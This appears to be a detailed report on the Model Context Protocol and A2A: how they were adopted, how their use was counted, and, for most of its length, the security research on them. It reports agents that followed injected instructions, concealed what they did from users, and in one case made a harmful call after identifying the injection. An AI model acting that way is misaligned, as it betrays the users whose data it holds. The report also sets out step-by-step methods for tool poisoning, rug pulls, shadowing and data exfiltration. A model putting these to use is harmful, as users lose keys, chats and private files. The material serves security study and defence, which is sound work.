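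Anthropic kept MCP for just over a year, then gave it on 9 December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had set up within the Linux Foundation. Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare and Bloomberg supported the fund. The maintainers, in Model Context Protocol (2025), presented the move as a guarantee that no vendor would control MCP. Day-to-day control changed less than ownership did. Anthropic promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* that the governance model would stay the same, and Soria Parra, who co-created MCP, was still a lead maintainer in November 2026.

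A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio into the same fund on 17 August 2026. By then, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250. In October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 members, including Ant Group, the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada.

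### Why companies adopted a competitor's standard

Both protocols were open source, so a rival could implement them without permission or a fee. OpenAI also gave up little by adopting MCP, because its models still produced tool calls as they had since 2023 and MCP only standardized where the tools came from. GitHub, which had built its Copilot assistant on function calling, has since described the integrations of that period as fragmented and brittle.

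Writing an MCP server took little effort from the start. Anthropic published development kits and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other popular systems, and advertised its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as good at writing new ones. Models soon did a large part of this work. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, looked for traces of coding agents in the public records of MCP servers. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, since the method misses unlabelled help.

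The benefit of joining also grew with each company that joined. Suppose 10 applications and 100 services already support MCP. An eleventh application can reach all 100 services by writing one client. A travel company can reach all 11 applications by writing one server, and it has more reason to do so once ChatGPT is among them. Model Context Protocol's anniversary post, *One Year of MCP* (2025), quotes a developer who played down the protocol's design: "The value is getting people to agree and do something." In the same post, Microsoft's Asha Sharma said that MCP helped the company's Foundry platform grow from a small set of tools to thousands in a year. The post collected praise from partners, so her account is weak evidence of what Microsoft considered when it adopted MCP.

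A2A adoption was harder to start. A new MCP application could connect to existing servers, but the first company to offer an A2A agent needed other companies to offer agents too, and it still had to arrange access with each of them. Hesitant companies could see from A2A's long list of launch partners that they would have others to connect to.

Neutral ownership, a popular explanation for the spread of both protocols, fits A2A better than MCP. OpenAI and Google committed to MCP about eight months before Anthropic gave up ownership of it. Microsoft, AWS and Cisco became founding members of the A2A project when Google handed it over. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) argues that A2A's partners, which include direct competitors, would not stay together if one of them owned it. The foundation is recommending its own services, but a company that builds its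 products on a rival's protocol does have an obvious reason to worry about who can change it.

### What became of the competing protocols

A2A was one of several attempts to connect agents. Another, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), merged into A2A in August 2025.

Cisco published AGNTCY in March 2025 with help from the software companies LangChain and Galileo. It does more than A2A, with software for finding agents, identifying them, carrying their messages and monitoring them. The Linux Foundation (2025) accepted the project on 29 July 2025, when it had more than 65 supporting companies. Google Cloud was among the members that joined then. AGNTCY now complements A2A more than it competes with it. Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, describes A2A as the "syntactic layer" for communication between agents and hopes to see richer forms of interaction built on it. AGNTCY is also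 one of several projects working on how agents find each other, which A2A leaves largely unspecified.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is an open-source project that aims to let agents on the open internet find and verify one another without a central authority. The Agentic AI Foundation did not list ANP among the projects that form the layers of its "stack" in August 2026, and there is little public evidence of how many people use it.

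Google and PayPal are extending A2A to payments through the Agent Payments Protocol, which adds purchase authorization to the messages that shopping and merchant agents exchange. More than 60 payment and financial organizations had backed the payments protocol by April 2026.

### Counting MCP servers

Almost every account of MCP's success includes the figures of 10,000 servers and 97 million downloads a month. Both appear to come from Anthropic's announcement of 9 December 2025, which claimed "more than 10,000 active public MCP servers" and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits. People were still quoting both figures as current in mid-2026, when downloads had more than quadrupled. Some also described the "active public" servers as servers "in production".

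Anthropic did not explain how it had counted the servers or defined "active". Two weeks earlier, the maintainers had said that the official registry, a public index that opened in September 2025, had "close to two thousand entries". Both figures can be right, because developers don't have to register their servers. They can publish them on GitHub, submit them to a commercial listing site or keep them inside their company.

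Researchers who did their own counts of MCP servers got very different totals, depending on where they looked and what they excluded. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected entries from several listing sites and discarded abandoned, placeholder and otherwise unusable ones. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a listing site, dropped repositories that no user had starred, and used a model to check that each of the rest was a server with clearly described tools. Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole official registry for *Same Name, Different Server*. AgentMarketIndex, a little-known market-data site, drew on the same registry for *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*.

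| Date | Source | Where it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* | Several listing sites, servers and clients together | 17,630 entries, 8,656 of them valid |
| October 2025 | *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* | One listing site, MCP Store | More than 20,000 |
| November 2025 | Model Context Protocol | Official registry | Close to 2,000 |
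| December 2025 | Anthropic | Not stated | More than 10,000 |
| February 2026 | Stein | GitHub and Smithery | 73,338 candidates, 19,388 verified |
| August 2026 | Kraishan | Official registry | 21,643 |
| December 2026 | AgentMarketIndex | Official registry | 78,140 |

About half of the entries in the first study and almost three quarters of Stein's candidates failed the studies' checks, so a raw count from a listing site is a poor measure of how many servers work. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 is plausible given the 8,656 valid entries counted a few months earlier, though the two counts may not cover the same servers.

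The official registry grew fast, but part of the jump from August to December 2026 may come from how servers were counted. Kraishan's snapshot already held 72,606 version records for its 21,643 servers, so a count that merged versions less thoroughly would be much higher.

Many working servers have few users. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviews earlier research on GitHub repositories, including a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found only 583 "non-toy" repositories, even though it required just ten stars.

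### Downloads and calls

The download figures are for software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code libraries that developers use to build clients and servers. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 90 million downloads in November 2025 and more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. The total had passed 5 billion, with over 4.5 billion in the second year. The paper's chart covers five programming languages, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the 97 million. On 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads across its main SDKs, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million.

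None of these figures measures the number of users. Companies often rebuild and test their software automatically, many times a day, and each build can download the SDK again, so one programmer's project may account for thousands of downloads. A remote server with many users may need only a few.

Server downloads are a slightly closer measure of actual use than SDK downloads, and they are far lower. Stein could match 3,854 of the 19,388 verified servers to download records and found 78 million downloads from November 2024 to February 2026. The Python and TypeScript SDKs alone exceeded that in one month. Official servers from companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Microsoft accounted for 45 million of the 78 million. About 90% of the downloads were for software development and other IT work, so the typical user of a downloaded server in early 2026 was probably a programmer.

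Stein cautions that a download records an installation, for example when a developer adds a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. It does not show whether the agent ever called the server's tools. The records also leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots, which are how most people without technical training would come across MCP.

Use is also heavily concentrated. In the 30 days before 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex measured 99 million installations of the packages named in the registry, and ten listings accounted for 64 million of them. It found no installation data for 53,334 of its 78,140 listings, but these may still be in use, since a remote server has nothing to install.

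Tool calls are the best measure, because each one means a model used a server. Only the companies that handle the calls can count them, and few publish the results. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, having more than doubled in the last month. It gives no absolute number, so the August total could still be modest if the January level was low. OpenAI was also expanding MCP support in ChatGPT at the time, and a single request, such as preparing for a meeting, can lead to calls to a calendar, an inbox and a file store.

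The absolute usage figures available are smaller than the download counts might suggest. Resend, an email service, passed one million MCP calls a month in the summer of 2026. Salesforce reported 4.5 million calls in the first weeks after it opened its platform to MCP in April. The Agentic AI Foundation has cited 20 million calls a month across 2,500 servers, an average of 8,000 per server. These figures come from the companies and the foundation that promote the protocol, but they show that people use MCP for ordinary work and that its use was growing quickly in 2026. Critics think this growth outran the protocol's security.

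### How much A2A is used

Nobody has published comparable figures for A2A. The Linux Foundation's first-anniversary announcement, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), reported that the number of supporting organizations had tripled since launch and that Microsoft and AWS had built the protocol into their platforms for developing agents. It mentioned production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT, but gave no number of agents, tasks or messages. Neither support from companies nor availability on cloud platforms shows how much A2A is used, since a company can endorse a standard without using it and few of a platform's customers may turn the feature on.

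According to the announcement, A2A's main code repository also had more than 22,000 stars on GitHub. In November 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page showed 6,198, down 70% from a year earlier. Users rarely remove stars, so a change in what the page counts seems more likely than a collapse of interest. The page also lists contributors from 262 organizations. This is better evidence of commitment than stars or logos, because someone at each organization had to do some work.

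The most specific examples come from China. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to Huawei's assistant and others so that users can send messages and start calls through them. This could lead to a very large number of exchanges on phones, but the foundation describes only what the software supports, not how often people use it. The foundation has also published an account of how the company Eon put A2A into production in its own multi-agent assistant. Handing work to another agent in the same company requires much less trust than the travel assistant needs when it deals with an airline.

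The best independent evidence of A2A's spread is a search for Agent Cards. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports requesting the card from its standard location on 36.1 million web domains and finding 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. If there were a large public market of A2A agents, with airlines and hotels offering agents that any assistant could call, a search this large should have found more cards.

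There are probably more A2A agents than the 310 the researchers counted. They accepted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, so an agent that still used a 2025 format could fail the test. A company that shares an agent with a few partners can give them the card directly, and one that uses A2A internally has no reason to publish a card at all. A2A's supporters mostly describe these two uses, and a search of public websites would miss nearly all of them. The 21,643 MCP servers in the official registry that summer are not a fair comparison, because developers submit servers to the registry so that others will find them.

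Even so, the evidence of adoption is much stronger for MCP. Outsiders can inspect its servers and measure installations, and several companies have reported MCP calls. For A2A, the public record is mainly partner lists, platform features and a few named deployments. This difference has also affected security research. Researchers could test attacks on MCP servers and applications already in use, whereas earlier work on attacks through A2A's Agent Cards took place mainly in controlled settings, according to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues.

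## Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

A host places the description of every connected tool in the model's context window, often without showing it to the user. *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), by Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for agents, showed how an attacker could exploit these descriptions. It described tool poisoning, rug pulls and tool shadowing. Invariant Labs tested poisoning and shadowing on a popular code editor.

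### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool description. An attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker publishes an MCP server with a tool that looks useful and adds instructions for the model to its description.
2. A user connects the server, and the host adds the description to the context window.
3. The user makes an ordinary request. The model treats the attacker's text as part of how the tool works and produces the calls the attacker wanted.
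4. The host runs those calls with the user's permissions, so the attacker receives data or changes something in the user's accounts.

Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant tried this on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Their server offered a tool that added two numbers and accepted a side note as a third input. In the tool's description, they instructed the model to fill the note with the contents of two private files, not to mention the files to the user, and to explain the arithmetic instead.

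Cursor's agent followed these instructions and sent the malicious server two files. One was the editor's MCP configuration file, which often holds login details for the user's other servers. The other was the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers. The attacker didn't need to break into the machine because the agent already had permission to read both files, just as Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to the billing file.

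Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window showed only a short name for the tool and a simplified view of the inputs. Even the expanded view left out the SSH key. A user who had asked for a sum saw a request to run an addition tool and had no reason to refuse it.

A user who reads the whole tool description may still miss hidden instructions. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines instructions written in special characters that reach the model but do not appear in the approval view.

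A tool with a poisoned description can do harm without being called. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, calls this "line jumping" because the description reaches the model before the user has approved any call. Trail of Bits wrote a description that falsely claimed every command on the user's computer needed a certain prefix. The prefix opened the user's home folder to every account on the machine. Claude Desktop and the other clients the company tested added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools.

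An attacker can also choose when the instructions take effect. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a poisoned tool that does nothing until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards the whole conversation to the attacker.

### Rug pulls

In a rug pull, a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. The attacker starts with an honest description, which the user reads and accepts. Later the server returns a different one, and the host loads it under the old approval. Inspecting a server carefully before installing it does not protect against this.

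Invariant Labs compares rug pulls to a known problem with public software repositories, where a package can become malicious after people have come to trust it. A rug pull can be harder to notice because a remote MCP server can change its descriptions without changing anything on the user's computer, while a developer normally has to install a new version of a package. In 2025, some clients showed users the description at installation but did not alert them when it changed.

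### Tool shadowing

In tool shadowing, one server's tool description changes how the model uses another server's tool. In their second experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious server that added numbers. In the addition tool's description, they falsely claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked the agent to email somebody else, it sent the email to the attacker instead. The agent didn't mention the change, which was visible only in the recipient's address inside the tool call.

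The addition tool never ran, and the log would have shown a request to send an email and a call to the trusted email tool. If the attacker had added the text through a rug pull, changing the description after the user approved it, the approved version would have looked harmless too.

MCP's isolation rule did not prevent this because the two servers never communicated. For the travel assistant, a weather tool's description could include an instruction to enter a stranger's contact address on every flight booking, and the airline would then send the user's tickets to that address.

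### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published a week after the company's first disclosure, combined a rug pull with shadowing. The test connected Cursor to a genuine server for a user's WhatsApp account and to a malicious one that offered a random fact of the day. The fact tool's description was harmless on the first launch, but from the second launch it contained instructions for the model to send outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the chats the model had already listed.

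When the user asked the agent to send a short greeting, it sent the attacker her message history as well. Only the history already in the context window leaked. Cursor again asked for confirmation, but it showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people would check against their contacts. The message seemed to contain only the greeting because the model had followed an instruction to put many spaces before the stolen text, and Cursor hid the scroll bar that would have revealed more text to the right.

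WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the messages, because the agent read them through the user's own account and sent them out the same way. Running the malicious server in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do, would not have helped either, because the server only had to supply a tool description.

On 9 April, Invariant added an experiment that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, which entered the context window when the agent listed the user's recent chats. The agent then sent the attacker the phone numbers of the user's contacts. This took more work because the message had to imitate the end of a record in the tool's output, much as SQL injection has to fit the surrounding command. The researchers suggested that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

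### Why the number of servers matters

Each server in a shared context can influence how the model uses the tools of every other server. The calendar's description can affect how the model sends email, and the email tool's description can affect how it edits the calendar. Counting each direction separately, *n* servers have *n*(*n* − 1) routes of influence, so the travel assistant's three servers have 6 and ten servers have 90.

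Each of these routes is only a possible attack, and a single malicious server among ten has nine of them. The user doesn't know which server might be malicious, and each one she adds makes it more likely that at least one is. If each server had, for illustration, an independent 2% chance of being malicious, the chance of at least one would rise from 2% with one server to about 18% with ten. The possible damage also grows, since one description could affect tools for email, files and payments. All this can happen inside a single agent, which complicates the question of whether shadowing is a multi-agent risk.

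### Whether MCP is at fault

Invariant called tool poisoning a "critical vulnerability" in MCP and the protocol's trust in tool descriptions a "fundamental flaw". In early April 2025, Elena Cross's *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security* listed poisoning, rug pulls and shadowing alongside unsafe server code, and blamed them on MCP's priorities. Cross wrote that MCP made connections easy but had no authentication standard and no way to verify that a tool was unaltered. Her point about authentication was already partly out of date, because the project had added an authorization framework in March.

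Invariant and Cross both had a commercial interest in the problem. Invariant promoted its own security software in its posts, and Cross ended by describing a scanner she wanted to build. But Invariant published enough detail for others to repeat its experiments, and others have since done so.

Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, replied on 9 April that the vulnerabilities were "not inherent to the MCP protocol itself". He argued that they arise whenever a model with tools reads text from an untrusted source, and asked what would happen if a stranger sent the user a WhatsApp message with similar instructions. Invariant added an experiment the same day showing that such an attack could work. The 2023 attack through ChatGPT plug-ins also supports his argument.

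Willison called shadowing "a huge issue" and thought that clients could prevent rug pulls by showing users each description and any later change. He urged developers to treat the MCP specification's recommendations on human approval as requirements, but he did not know how to make tool use safe in general.

Trail of Bits blamed MCP's design more directly, calling the problem an "architectural flaw". The company argued that poisoned descriptions defeat two protections MCP is supposed to provide: that a tool can do harm only when someone calls it, and that one server cannot interfere with another.

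Much of the disagreement is about what should count as a flaw in MCP. Willison is right about the underlying weakness, since no connection standard can make a language model reliably separate instructions from data. But Invariant has the stronger case on rug pulls and on what users see, because MCP's designers allowed servers to rewrite their tool descriptions after approval and did not require hosts to display them. Shadowing could occur in any application that loads tools from several suppliers, but MCP has made such combinations routine.

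### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

Invariant showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would work. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a larger test from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They wrote 1,348 cases with the help of language models and checked them by hand. Each case paired a harmless request with a poisoned tool. They placed that tool's description in the model's prompt next to the tools of one real server and recorded the calls the model produced. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to carry it out.

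The tests covered 16 models, four of them with reasoning switched both on and off, which made 20 settings. The attacks' average success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% against Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered one input of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the model call a different tool succeeded less often, perhaps because an extra call is easier to recognise as out of place.

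Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. For example, reasoning raised the success rate of attacks against Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%.

Later results do not support this as a general rule. For *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models against 45 attacks in July 2026. They tested each model in 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and through a direct connection, which made 9,720 combinations. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they ran the tools, planted a fake secret in a folder and set up a server to record anything the agents sent to it.

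The overall success rate was 22.9%, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's three newest models in the test were all below 2%, compared with 14.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Mistral, the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. How a developer trains its models probably matters more than how capable or recent they are.

In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection in its output and then made the harmful call anyway.

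Shaikh and Montaruli counted any executed call that served the attack as a success, even if no data got out. They confirmed that the fake secret reached their server in 255 runs, less than 3% of those they scored. That figure is a lower bound because many of the other successful attacks called imitation tools that recorded the attempt without sending anything.

The two studies got very different results for some models. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in the first and 3.6% in the second. Evidently, an attack's wording and the way researchers present it to the model can greatly change the result. Wang and colleagues also found this when they took attacks from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. Against one version of Qwen3-8b, the moved attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for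 attacks written for descriptions. Invariant had found a similar problem when moving an attack out of a tool description. Its text failed in a WhatsApp message until the researchers adapted it.

Success rates like these are poor predictions of what a determined attacker could do. Both studies used attacks written in advance, but a real attacker could revise the wording after each failure. Neither study varied the number of servers, so they don't show whether a poisoned description becomes more or less effective when an agent connects to more of them.

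### What differed between clients

Users deal with a finished product, which may add warnings or restrictions to what the model does. Huang, Huang and colleagues compared seven such products in November 2025 and published the results in March 2026 in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. They call the products clients, although most are hosts in MCP's terms.

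They tested four poisoned tools on each client. The first, adapted from Invariant's addition tool, was designed to steal private files. The others were designed to log the user's activity, create a link with a hidden destination, and download and run a script.

| Client | Model | Attacks prevented | Partly successful | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
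| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers report success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor, but with only four attacks, 100% means four out of four. Claude Desktop's 0% leaves out a partial success, in which the logging tool stayed available and could still run if the user asked for it. Without partial successes, four other clients also scored 0%.

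Cursor gave no warnings, showed little of each call's inputs and had no injection detection that the researchers could find. It read both private files and passed them on, as it had in Invariant's experiment seven months earlier. It also ran the logging tool before other tools because the description claimed the highest priority. Cline showed the inputs in full and warned the user when it detected a likely injection. But it still downloaded and ran a script when explicitly told to, if the web address did not look suspicious.

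Other clients resisted some attacks for reasons other than deliberate checks. Claude Desktop did not screen tool descriptions, but its model refused to read the private files. Gemini CLI and Claude Code avoided the deceptive link because they run in a text-only terminal, where the researchers could not create one. Five of the seven clients did not automatically screen tool descriptions, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, had only partial checks.

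Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The comparison cannot establish this, because Cursor, Cline, Gemini CLI and Langflow did not all use the same model as the rest. Better evidence comes from the clients that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Desktop and Continue prevented the theft of private files, while Claude Code only partly prevented it. The choice of client made some difference among these clients, but far less than the range from 0% to 100% suggests.

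Another test gave a much less favourable picture of Claude Desktop. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, ran each of their attacks 15 times on three platforms:

| Attack | Claude Desktop (Claude Opus 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-4.1) | Cursor (automatic model choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rug pull | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Tool shadowing | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |

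Claude Desktop ran a newer model in these tests than in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, yet tool poisoning succeeded against it every time. Cursor had the worst record in that comparison, but shadowing attacks succeeded against it least often here. A client that blocks one poisoned description may let another through, so testing a product against a handful of attacks cannot establish that it is safe.

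The frameworks that developers use to build agents mostly made less difference than the models. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, nine of the 12 set-ups had overall attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the attacks. These rates are averages, though, and for Llama 4 Maverick the rate differed by 36.5 percentage points between frameworks.

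### Who should check the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The team behind MCP's development kit replied that the host protects users from rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, said its library is supposed to pass on what a server provides and is the wrong place to validate it. Microsoft said that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its AutoGen framework's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, also treats servers as something users choose to trust, but agreed to explain the implications more clearly.

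Each answer has some merit. A library that altered descriptions could break legitimate tools, and any program can do harm if its user installs malicious software. But the MCP team's answer depends on hosts reviewing calls, and most open-source hosts in the survey of approval steps did not ask the user by default. Even when a host does ask, it may show the user as little as Cursor did in Invariant's experiments. Microsoft and deepset leave users to decide which servers to trust, but in a rug pull the server changes after the user has decided to trust it.

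## Data leaks and software flaws in ordinary servers

The servers in the tool-poisoning experiments were malicious, but an agent can also leak data through a legitimate server whose tool descriptions never change. Many servers fetch text that other people wrote, such as emails or the WhatsApp message that Invariant Labs used in April 2025. If that text contains a hostile instruction, inspecting the server would not reveal it.

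### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Whether such an instruction leads to a theft depends on what else the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data; exposure to untrusted content, which can contain the attacker's instruction; and a way to communicate with the outside world. If one is missing, the theft fails. The travel assistant has all three because it can open the user's passport scan, read email from strangers and send email.

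The outside channel is hard to close because any tool that can request a web page can send out stolen text by including it in the address. An image that loads or a link that the user clicks can leak text in the same way.

Willison listed 14 earlier cases of researchers finding this kind of leak in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. With MCP, users combine servers from different suppliers themselves, so perhaps no vendor sees the whole combination. A file server, a web reader and an email server can each be reasonable to install, but connecting all three to one agent creates the danger.

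He advises users to avoid the combination, which would rule out much of what makes an assistant useful. His advice also covers only data theft. A stranger's email could lead the assistant to cancel a user's flight without any private data leaving her accounts.

### The GitHub case

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent use the user's account to read issues and files and propose changes, so this one server provides all three capabilities.

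Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May, showed what an attacker could do with it. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up an account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker filed an issue on the public repository. According to the text that Willison quoted in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, it praised the project, regretted that the author was not better known, and asked the reader to look through the descriptions of all the author's repositories and write about them.
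2. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.
3. The agent fetched the issues through GitHub's server, which put the attacker's request in the context window.
4. The agent read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository that anyone could read.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each call by default, but Invariant noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The agent acted as a confused deputy because it had access to private repositories that the attacker couldn't read.

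Invariant called this a critical vulnerability affecting the GitHub server, but also wrote that it was "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself" and that GitHub could not fix it alone. The second description is more accurate. The researchers demonstrated the attack on accounts they controlled and gave no success rate. The demonstration involved one agent, one legitimate server and one piece of malicious text.

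Invariant proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. That would have stopped this leak, but it would also block legitimate tasks that span two repositories. In August, GitHub (2025) added a narrower safeguard that scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, access keys and similar secrets. The scan would probably have missed the most personal details in Invariant's demonstration, such as a salary and a plan to move abroad, because they lack the recognisable format that access keys often have.

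### Two flaws from 2025

MCP clients, servers and developer tools contain the same kinds of programming mistakes as other software. Researchers register such flaws in a public catalogue under a CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and score their severity from 0 to 10. Two of the most serious MCP flaws in 2025 let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer without needing a language model to follow a hostile instruction.

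The first, CVE-2025-6514, scored 9.6 and was in mcp-remote, a small program that lets a host built for local servers connect to remote ones. When a remote server requires the user to log in, it supplies the address of its login page, which mcp-remote opens in a browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) showed that the program did not check this address properly. On Windows, it passed the address through PowerShell, which runs typed commands, so a malicious server could run a command by putting it inside the address. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had less control over what they did.

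The attack worked during connection setup, before the user had made a request, so approving individual tool calls would not have prevented it. Guides from Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face all recommended mcp-remote, so a careful developer might have installed it. The maintainer fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16.

In GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". CISA entered this within half an hour of the record's publication, so the entry is weak evidence of what attackers did afterwards.

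The second flaw, CVE-2025-49596, scored 9.4 and affected MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers. Inspector runs a small web service on the developer's computer that starts whatever command it receives. Before version 0.14.1, it did not check who had sent the command. Lumelsky (2025) demonstrated in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that a malicious web page could send one through the developer's browser. The developer only had to visit the page while Inspector was running. The page used the network address 0.0.0.0, which led back to the developer's machine and which some browsers failed to block.

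MCP's first specification required HTTP servers to check which website a request came from, but Anthropic's own tool lacked that check. According to Lumelsky, a researcher first reported the problem to Anthropic on 26 March 2025. The public advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), is dated 13 June and credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable. Anthropic's fix added the check and a secret token for each session.

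### OX Security and the command that runs first

To start a local server, a client runs a command such as `python myapp.py` on the user's machine. Anthropic's development kits take that command from the application's settings and run it without checking that it starts an MCP server. If someone enters a command that deletes files, the kit runs it, deleting the files, and then reports an error because no server responded.

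This is no great danger while the user writes her own settings. It becomes a serious one when an application lets strangers write them. In April 2026 OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reported that many applications did. OX, a company that sells security software, grouped the flaws into four families in OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*:

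- **Open settings pages.** LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, let any visitor obtain a session token and add a server with a command of the visitor's choice. OX counted 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet, although its developers had designed it for local use.
- **Filters that failed.** Flowise and Upsonic accepted only a short list of commands. One of these was `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages but has an option that runs any other command too.
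- **Prompt injection.** In the code editor Windsurf, hostile web content could make the agent add a server to its own settings file, and the editor then ran the command without asking. Cursor, Claude Code and several others required at least one click from the user.
- **Hidden options.** Letta and DocsGPT offered only remote servers on their settings pages. Their software still accepted a local one if an attacker edited the request before sending it.

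OX's researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers. This is stronger evidence than a test on a researcher's laptop because it shows that working services were open to attack, but it does not show that criminals had attacked them. OX made more than 30 disclosures, which led to at least ten CVE entries. It also submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

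OX found a little over 7,000 vulnerable servers on the public internet. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the company extrapolated from these to its headline estimate of 200,000, so more than 96% of that total is unobserved. The headline figure of 150 million counts downloads, not users. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives 73 million for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to about OX's total. Adding them may count some installations twice, since software built on the kit usually downloads the kit as well.

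### Anthropic's reply

In January 2026, OX asked Anthropic to change the development kits, and Anthropic declined. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, Anthropic described running the command as an explicit part of how local servers work and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". It held application developers responsible for checking untrusted input. LangChain and FastMCP gave similar answers about their own libraries. Anthropic did change its security documentation to advise caution with local servers.

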